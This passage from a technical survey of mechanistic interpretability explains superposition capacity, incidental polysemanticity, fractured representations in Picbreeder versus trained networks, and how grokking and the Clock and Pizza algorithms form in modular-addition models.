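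Scherlis and colleagues calculated where these boundaries lie for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer squaring neurons than inputs. The answer depends on kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails that Elhage's group used on the residual stream. If the inputs have kurtosis $k$ above 3, then a feature of importance $v_i$ shares a dimension when

$$\frac{2}{k-1}\,\lambda < v_i < \lambda,$$

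where $\lambda$ is set by the total capacity available. More important features get their own dimension, and the network ignores less important ones. If the kurtosis is 3 or lower, no features share.

For example, a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ has a kurtosis of $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the time it is active. Sharing is therefore possible only when such features are active less than a third of the time. If they are active 5% of the time, features with an importance between about a tenth of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$ will share. If a researcher finds a few clean features in a network like this, they are probably the most important ones, and the rest may not be as clean.

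The exact shapes generalize less reliably than the trade-off. In the squaring network, all the overlapping directions belong to one large block, whereas the ReLU model has separate pentagons and pairs. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry they found was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

### Which features a decoder can recover

Stored features are useful only if a decoder, such as the next layer, can recover their values. Shi and colleagues stress that how much can be recovered depends on the decoder. For two features stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of each feature when $p$ is small, while the best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. Researchers often test for a concept with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict whether the concept is present. A low score does not prove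 that the concept is absent, because a nonlinear decoder might still recover it.

For larger layers, suppose that there are $d$ features and at most $k$ are active at once. The survey compares how wide the layer must be for two kinds of decoder:

| Decoder | Sufficient width | Effect of doubling $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map, within error $\varepsilon$ | of order $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$ | roughly four times the width |
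| Sparse optimisation, exact | of order $k \log(d/k)$ | roughly twice the width |

Sparse optimisation means running a separate search on each input for a small set of active features that accounts for the activations. Garg and colleagues proved the linear result. They also proved a lower bound showing that the nearly quadratic growth is unavoidable when $k$ is small compared with $d$. Both formulas depend only logarithmically on the total number of features. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, and the main limit is how many are active together.

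These guarantees hold for suitably designed directions, which a trained network may not have. For example, three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane are as far apart as possible, but if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from no features being active. No equally general result exists for a transformer's MLP block, which applies a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, because the outcome depends on the nonlinearity and on the inputs. The formulas also assume that the directions are known, but a researcher studying a trained network has to find them first, which is a harder problem.

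A network must also compute new features from the stored ones, which requires more width than storing them does. Adler and Shavit, whose work the survey reviews, considered networks that must produce any requested list of $d'$ outputs of the form "feature A and feature B are both active". Storing these outputs takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d'$ if few are active at once, but computing them in a fixed number of layers takes a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$.

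Training does not always find shared computations, even when they are possible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network served half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. An earlier version of this task seemed to produce sharing under squared error, but Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixture in the target. The choice of objective can therefore determine whether neurons are polysemantic, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

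### Two features on one neuron by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity. An earlier research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a network much like Elhage's. The network has no biases and at least as many neurons as features, and each training input contains exactly one active feature. The loss includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the absolute size of the activations (L1 regularisation), which pushes each feature to use few neurons.

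Consider the weight $w$ that connects feature $i$ to one neuron. If we leave out constant factors and the influence of other features, gradient descent changes its size at the rate

$$\frac{d|w|}{dt} = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,|w| - \lambda.$$

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1 - \|W_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the feature's total squared weight $\|W_i\|^2$ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more connections until only one neuron is left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

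Two unrelated features, say dogs and airplanes, can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. With $m$ neurons, the probability of this is $1/m$ for any particular pair of features. Since $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

If 100 features fall at random on 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs and about five collisions, even though 900 neurons could stay empty.

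Training removes about half of these collisions. If both weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and the resulting error pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative, so the ReLU at the output stops each feature from activating the other's output. The shared neuron then causes no error, and gradient descent doesn't move the features to separate neurons. We should therefore expect roughly $n^2/4m$ lasting polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in the example. In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts followed this formula, which gives 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest.

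A hundred neurons provide enough room for 100 features. But chance collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, and even with 10,000 neurons, 100 features would produce half a collision on average. Lecomte and colleagues suggest changing the course of training instead of adding neurons. One could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

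The sparsity penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron and occasionally puts two on the same one. Removing it would not give clean neurons, because without it this hidden layer has no special axes and every neuron would carry a little of every feature. This is compatible with *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), where too weak a penalty produced more polysemantic solutions and too strong a penalty hurt performance. In those experiments, starting the neurons with a negative average bias worked about as well as the best penalty without changing the objective, so the result of training depended on its starting point as well as on what it was minimising.

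Lecomte and colleagues also name neural noise as a source of this kind of polysemanticity. This noise disturbs the activations, not the gradients.

The main doubt concerns the training data, in which no input contains two active features. Storing two features with opposite signs therefore does not increase the loss. If both could be active at once, they would cancel, as in the two-feature example above. One reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training continued for long enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely co-occur, but that the effect was worth measuring. The pressure to separate two independent features is proportional to how often they coincide, which is once in a million inputs if each is active once in a thousand. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron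 polysemanticity* argues that regularisation or gradient noise could outweigh such a weak pressure. Minibatches might therefore help to keep features mixed, though the essay does not demonstrate this in a real model.

### Why a mixed response does not prove superposition

Polysemanticity describes how a neuron responds, whereas superposition describes how feature directions are arranged. Either can occur without the other. In the flat-price network, for example, neurons that carry $a + d$ and $a - d$ each respond to both floor area and distance, but the two feature directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition.

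Even in a layer with special axes, as Bereska and Gavves note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a network could represent features as combinations of neurons. Sometimes the task itself calls for combinations. The Alignment Forum essay gives the example of multiplying two numbers with a layer of ReLU neurons. Such a layer can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

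approximating each square with straight pieces. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to either number and might call them polysemantic. One could equally say that the sum and the difference are the real features.

A neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may also represent a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. A reader of the essay imagined a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. To someone who has not studied thermodynamics, it would seem to respond to two unrelated things, warmth and the mixing of two gases.

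To establish superposition, Shi and colleagues require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. These conditions don't show that the layer has too few dimensions for its features, since two features that overlap by chance can meet both conditions in a layer full of idle neurons. Researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions to show that. A list of the inputs that activate a neuron establishes neither superposition nor a shortage of dimensions.

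### Evidence from language models

Many neurons in trained language models have no simple description. In one study, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of them, less than 2%, but these figures don't show why such neurons are common.

Crowding is clearest in a language model's output layer, which has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, usually many more than the residual stream has dimensions. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi's survey reviews, predicted that loss would fall in proportion to $1/m$ as models get wider. Across a set of open language models, they fitted an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. They treated tokens as the features and did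 not measure the intermediate layers, which contain most of the neurons researchers want to explain.

Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in those neurons comes from lack of room, rotation or chance. Bereska and Gavves adopt lack of room as a working hypothesis, and the Alignment Forum essay also attributes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity to it. Other researchers argue that superposition is a misdiagnosis in real networks. The capacity thresholds and the collision formula come from toy models.

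Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested a simpler explanation for part of the overlap in language models, which is that some concepts share a word. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two concepts. Using 407 words with several meanings, they compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, and others used different words with the same meaning. In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

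The difference shrank in deeper layers, as expected if models determine a word's meaning from context over successive layers. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the layers do more than inherit this overlap from the input. They proposed that, if so, the relative effect of word form should be larger inside the MLP blocks than in the raw token vectors. But it was 0.71 to 0.88 in the raw vectors, whereas it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2 and averaged 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B. Much of the overlap may therefore come from the input. It would be a mistake to count it as evidence that the network has compressed two concepts into one neuron.

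They also examined neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic. On inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs that activated such neurons shared a word. This figure applies only to those inputs and is not the share of neurons that were misclassified. When they corrected the score for word form, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They regard this as a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. The same confusion affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate mixed features. Between 18% and 36% of their active features blended different senses of a word.

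## Networks with the same output and different insides

Two networks can give the same outputs while their hidden layers differ, as the two versions of the flat-price network did. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined a real pair that draw the same picture of a skull. The network that visitors to a website bred over many generations has orderly parts, while the parts of the one trained by gradient descent look fragmented. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training tends to produce this fragmentation however good the output is, and they call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis.

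### A network that draws one picture

Each network in the comparison draws a single image. It takes the position of a pixel and returns that pixel's colour:

$$(x, y, d, 1) \;\longrightarrow\; (h, s, v).$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre, the 1 is a constant input, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. We can plot a hidden neuron the same way, by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there. We then don't have to guess from a few examples what the neuron responds to, as researchers had to with InceptionV1.

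The neurons use a mixture of nonlinear functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped Gaussian. A neuron that applies a Gaussian to $x$ has the same activation at $x$ and $-x$, which is a simple way to make a picture symmetric.

The website, Picbreeder, ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks, which started small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue breeding from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,758 published images in the surviving data and traces one line of descent from a face through an eye and a frog to a car. The site set no target, and visitors could change their minds whenever something more interesting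 turned up. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before any picture looked like a skull.

### Two skulls

The evolved skull network is an irregular graph whose connections often skip several steps. Kumar and colleagues first tried training this wiring from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. They therefore converted the network into ordinary layers by sorting the neurons so that each came after the ones it depends on, and adding neurons that pass values along unchanged wherever a connection skipped layers. The converted network does the same computation as the original. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it to match the colours of the skull. The image it produces looks identical to the original.

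The two networks' hidden neurons behave differently. The evolved network has only 24 distinct activation patterns, and its remaining neurons repeat these patterns to carry a value forward. Symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's patterns are fine, irregular stripes and blotches. Kumar and colleagues found no symmetric encoding of the image's two sides in any of its 12 layers before the output.

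They also varied individual weights gradually to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. They picked examples that showed each network at its best while trying to keep them representative, and released the complete set.

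Early symmetry accounts for much of this contrast. If every neuron in a layer has the same activation at $x$ and $-x$, so does any weighted sum of those neurons, and changing the later weights cannot break the symmetry. The real skull is slightly lopsided, so this holds only approximately.

Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained version, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem. Networks that used only ReLU neurons also had disorderly internal representations, so the unusual mixture of activation functions is not the cause.

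### What the four terms mean

A representation is fractured when separate pieces of a network handle the same concept, and unified when a single piece handles it wherever it occurs. It is entangled when things that ought to vary independently interfere with each other, and factored when they do not.

A one-dimensional face with eyes at $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$ shows the first distinction. Let $T$ be a bump that is 1 at zero and falls to 0 within a distance of 0.2. We can draw the eyes in two ways:

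$$T(|x| - c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad T(x - c_1) + T(x + c_2).$$

When $c$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ all equal 0.5, the two formulas agree at every point, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But raising $c$ to 0.6 in the first formula, which is unified, moves both eyes outwards, while raising $c_1$ to 0.6 in the second, which is fractured, moves only the right eye.

The flat-price network whose neurons carry $a+d$ and $a-d$ is entangled, because changing one of its output weights alters the influence of both floor area and distance.

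All four terms depend on a judgement about what counts as one concept. That judgement is easy for the two halves of a skull, but harder for a language model, because we don't know in advance which pieces of knowledge should use the same parts of the network.

### What could have caused the difference

Kumar and colleagues call their training procedure SGD, but each of the 100,000 steps used all 65,536 pixels of the image. The gradient noise was therefore zero, so random minibatches cannot have caused the fracture. For the same reason, the theorem on how minibatch noise can bring separately trained networks into agreement does not apply here. The random starting weights may still have contributed to the fracture.

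The same architecture can hold the evolved solution, so a shortage of neurons does not cause the fracture. The fracture therefore differs from the superposition in Elhage's toy models, where the network had more features to represent than dimensions.

The eye example suggests how gradient descent could arrive at a fractured solution. Suppose training starts from the second formula, with both bumps slightly out of place. The slope for $c_1$ depends only on pixels near the right eye, and the slope for $c_2$ only on pixels near the left. Each constant reaches 0.5 separately, and training stops when the error falls to zero. The formula keeps both bumps because the objective doesn't reward replacing them with one.

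Kumar and colleagues attribute fracture to the pursuit of a single fixed target rather than to gradient descent itself, and they expect other optimisers to cause it too. Their most relevant evidence is a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This is evidence that gradient descent is not the only cause, though size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

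The skull comparison alone cannot show why the two networks differ inside, because too much else differed between them. Gradient descent trained one toward a fixed target, and that network was full-sized from the start. The other had no target and grew through random changes, while people who probably liked symmetric pictures chose which versions to keep.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, separated some of these factors. They kept the fixed target and gradient-based training, but preserved the evolved network's sparse wiring inside the layered form and randomised only the other weights. With suitable settings, the trained network's insides became partly orderly, with many symmetric hidden patterns, so a fixed target does not always produce complete disorder. But the wiring came from the breeding and may have passed on some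 of its order.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. They trained a dense network, looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activation patterns, removed one of each pair and trained the remaining network further. Repeating these steps reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving patterns were clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when they left the same number of weights, so which connections survived mattered more than how many. The results were best at a particular number of layers for each picture and worsened quickly with more or fewer.

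Do and colleagues measured order by nudging each nonzero weight and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull, butterfly or apple. The score is the fraction of weights that pass. The standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while removing near-duplicates gave scores that started at 0.05 and rose with better optimisers. The measure is rough, since a weight with no visible effect would also pass. But together with the hidden patterns, the scores suggest that dense wiring and duplicated neurons account for part of the disorder.

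### Three pictures and a choice of axes

The skull, the butterfly and the apple are three pictures out of thousands, but they are probably not flukes. Huizinga and colleagues reported in 2018 that Picbreeder networks commonly have weights that control meaningful parts of a picture. Earle's group has since rebuilt the site with AI agents in place of the visitors. The rebuilt site could supply new networks to compare, although the group studied the pictures and their ancestry rather than the networks' insides.

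A more serious limitation is that a small, orderly network drew each target. This makes the comparison clean, because we know that an orderly solution exists, but we do not know this for a photograph or for English text. Do and colleagues applied their pruning method to images from outside Picbreeder and again found symmetric hidden patterns, though the results were weaker for scenes with highly varied backgrounds.

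The weight test also resembles the process that produced the evolved networks, in which Picbreeder changed weights at random and people kept the pictures they liked. A network would have had few descendants if most changes ruined its picture. Gradient descent applies no such selection, so we should expect the evolved network to do better on this test. Its advantage is real, but it may come from generations of selection for useful variation rather than from the absence of a target.

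The trained network may still be orderly, but along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised but far less orderly than the evolved ones. Second, they changed groups of weights together along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight in a randomly rotated layer. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one became distorted.

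These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out every choice of axes. In the fractured version of the eyes, raising $c_1$ and $c_2$ by the same amount keeps the face symmetric. A random direction would almost never change them equally, especially in a network with hundreds of other weights. The second check therefore shows that orderly directions are rare in the trained network, but a few could still exist.

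### Adding order to the objective

If the objective is at fault because it scores only outputs, we could add a term that scores the network's internal representations. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) did this with an autoencoder they call a unified factored organizer. This second network is trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. In one version, the input is a single neuron's activation pattern over the whole picture, and the narrow layer has two dimensions. A regular pattern should be easier to reconstruct than an irregular one.

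Let $r_k$ be the activations of neuron $k$ on all $n$ pixels, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\hat r_k$ be the reconstruction. For a network with $K$ hidden neurons, the new objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{Kn} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|\hat r_k - r_k\|^2.$$

The rescaling stops the main network from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations. The strength $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises gradually, which gives the network time to start learning the picture.

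The autoencoder trains at the same time as the main network. If it learned to reconstruct every pattern, including the messy ones, it would no longer put pressure on the main network. Sheppard and colleagues therefore updated it using only the quarter of each neuron's activations that it already reconstructed best, so the main network had to make the rest easier to reconstruct. A second version compresses a whole layer's activations at one pixel into four numbers.

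They trained networks to draw the butterfly with the Adam optimiser, again using every pixel at each step. Without the organizer, the hidden patterns were mostly irregular, although a few neurons captured some of the butterfly's symmetry. With the organizer, more of the patterns were symmetric and followed the shape of the wings. The target, the layered architecture and the use of gradients stayed the same, so a more orderly result does not require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's.

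The improvement was incomplete and depended on the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The version that compresses individual neurons also produced many redundant copies of regular patterns. Regular patterns are easier to look at, but a unified representation is supposed to handle each concept once. The penalty favors patterns that are easy to compress, and many neurons can share the same one.

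Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the method helps a network learn division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, $5/2 = 51$, because $2 \times 51 = 102 = 97 + 5$, which wraps around to 5. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems, in minibatches of 512. Such networks usually memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay explained in the next section. The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, that the transformer took to solve 99% of the held-out problems.

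| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each MLP neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs succeeded) | no median (1 of 8 succeeded) |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 succeeded) |
| A layer's MLP neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |

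With weight decay, the organizers made learning about 2 to 12 times faster. Without it, the largest speed-up was 114 times, though two of the eight runs in that setting failed. The speed-ups are measured in transformer steps, so they exclude the computation needed to train and run the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues also found the settings for each version by trial and error.

A control experiment showed that some of the benefit comes simply from forcing the activations into a few dimensions. When an autoencoder with fixed random weights compressed whole layers, the transformer needed 41,000 steps for the MLP neurons and 33,000 for the attention weights, compared with 98,000 with weight decay alone. This autoencoder had learned nothing about regular patterns. Trained autoencoders gave better results in both cases, so learning also helped.

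### From pictures to language models

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker for large models, where it would matter most. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different procedures for adding different kinds of objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In tests from spring 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

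Such failures are evidence about old models, and even for those models they don't show how the computation works. Replacing every other word, for example, may be harder because the remaining words still have to make grammatical sense. Correct output doesn't show how the computation works either. The network trained to draw a skull produces a perfect picture, though its internal representation is fractured. Similarly, we cannot tell from GPT-4's correct sums whether it has one procedure for adding or several good ones.

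Studies that look inside a network provide better evidence. Researchers examined a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello and found that it tracked the board with many local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and the neighbouring B4 and C4 were occupied. A person would use one rule for capturing pieces anywhere on the board, so the network's many local rules fit the definition of fracture well.

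Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry. As a general explanation, this conflicts with the toy models, in which sharing dimensions lowers the loss, so even a perfect optimiser would produce superposition. Sheppard and colleagues, more cautiously, do not treat polysemanticity as a sign of fracture, and they allow that a representation can be good even if people find it hard to interpret.

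For newer language models, they cite evidence on both sides. Several groups have found smooth, regular structures in the activations that represent counting, days of the week and colours. But Dong and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when prompts were changed without altering their meaning. One explanation they consider is that models form unified representations of subjects that are common in the training data and fractured ones of rarer subjects. If that is right, researchers who test their methods mainly on common concepts such as weekdays will underestimate how hard the rest of the model is to explain.

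## How internal structure forms during training

The finished skull network gives few clues about the order in which its parts appeared. Researchers can follow how the structure forms from start to finish in networks trained on modular addition, because they know which algorithm the trained network uses and can measure how much of it is in place at each stage of training.

### Memorising first, generalising later

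In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo the prime 113. Modulo 7, for example, $3 + 5 = 1$. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes, that accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delay, known as grokking, in 2022.

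Nanda and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so neither grokking nor the structure they found in the network requires minibatch noise. They trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights.

### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around circles, as LeDoux's networks did. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the identities

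$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct.

Take $P = 7$, $k = 1$ and the sum $3 + 5$. Each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes $(-0.90, 0.43)$ and 5 becomes $(-0.22, -0.97)$, with the cosine first. The identities give

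$$(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62,$$
$$(0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78.$$

The point $(0.62, 0.78)$ is the position of the number 1. The scores for the answers 0 to 6 are

$$(0.62,\ 1,\ 0.62,\ -0.22,\ -0.90,\ -0.90,\ -0.22).$$

With 113 possible answers, one circle separates the right answer from some wrong ones too weakly. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, the answer that is off by 8 scores $-0.99$, so its total for the two frequencies is almost zero, while the right answer's is 2. An answer that is off by 16 still totals 1.96 for these two frequencies, but adding frequency 52 lowers its total to 1.30, compared with 3 for the right answer.

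The identities require multiplication, which attention can perform. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and here both depended on the inputs. Two of the four heads computed products in this way. A simple single-frequency formula closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP block.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see what changes. When they kept only the five frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

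### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network, and they defined two progress measures to do so. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the outputs, so this loss falls as the algorithm starts to work. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should do it little harm.

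During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell together with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network gradually replaced its memorised answers with the circular algorithm. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped suddenly. The algorithm was largely in place well before this drop, but leftover memorisation had until then disturbed the answers to new pairs.

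Weight decay favours the circular algorithm because that algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. In these experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But the division network in Sheppard's experiments eventually generalised without weight decay, though far more slowly. It trained on minibatches, and the experiment does not show whether minibatch noise had the same effect as weight decay. Given enough training pairs, Nanda's networks generalised with no delay.

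### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can solve the same task differently. They call Nanda's algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could no longer use them to multiply, it still learned modular addition and placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two positions instead of adding their angles. They call this method the Pizza.

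On our circle of seven numbers, the pairs $(0, 1)$ and $(3, 5)$ both add up to 1. Their midpoints lie at 25.7 and 205.7 degrees, on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line. Each answer has its own line, so the network needs to find the line and ignore the side. Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons can easily produce them, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score for answer $c$ is approximately

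$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.90 for $(0, 1)$, 0.62 for $(3, 5)$ and 0.22 for $(2, 6)$, which are nearly opposite. The right answer therefore gets a weak score for $2 + 6$, whereas the Clock gives it a score of 1 for every pair. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. In one Pizza network modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

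The two algorithms are easy to confuse. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its outputs, and the Pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who knew only the Clock algorithm could find the expected circles and a fairly good fit, yet be wrong about how the network adds.

Networks tended to learn the Clock algorithm when attention was stronger and the Pizza algorithm when layers were wider, but many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and of those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Zhong and colleagues also found embeddings shaped like lines and more complicated curves, but did not work out the algorithms behind them. They also trained on full batches, so this variety comes from the architecture, the training settings and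 the random starting weights.

### How much of an explanation carries over

Even networks that use the Clock differ in their details. Another of Nanda's networks, with the same design but a different random start, used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. A researcher who has the explanation knows what to look for in a new network, but still has to find its frequencies.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained networks to combine two elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and use the product to find the answer. A group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks differed in which sets they learned, how many they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this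 as evidence for weak universality, the idea that networks share general principles but implement them in arbitrary ways.

But *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) disputed the shared principle. It found no evidence that such networks multiply matrices, apart from the trivial case of single numbers. It found instead that the networks count cosets, which are certain equal-sized sets of group elements. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves object 1 to place 3. The number of cosets of this kind that contain both the true result and a candidate answer equals the number of objects that the two rearrangements put in the same place. The matrix method would compute the same number, up to a constant, so the two accounts predict much the same outputs. Both also predict that removing the relevant weights will do damage, so Chughtai's ablations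 could not settle which was right.

More recent work has looked for what these solutions have in common. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no such factors, but each neuron can still narrow the answer down to numbers close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs, with the number of frequencies growing roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) adds a geometric argument that the Pizza's representation is a flattened version of a more general doughnut-shaped one.

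Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is. The common template predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but not that one network will be less confident about $2 + 6$ than about $0 + 1$.

An explanation of one network sometimes applies to another only after a change of coordinates. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent messiness to the method of analysis. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so we can multiply by adding exponents. For example, $2 \times 6 = 3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5 = 5$. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and reveals the familiar circular algorithm.

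### The local learning coefficient

Unlike Nanda's progress measures, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be measured without already understanding the algorithm a model has learned. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

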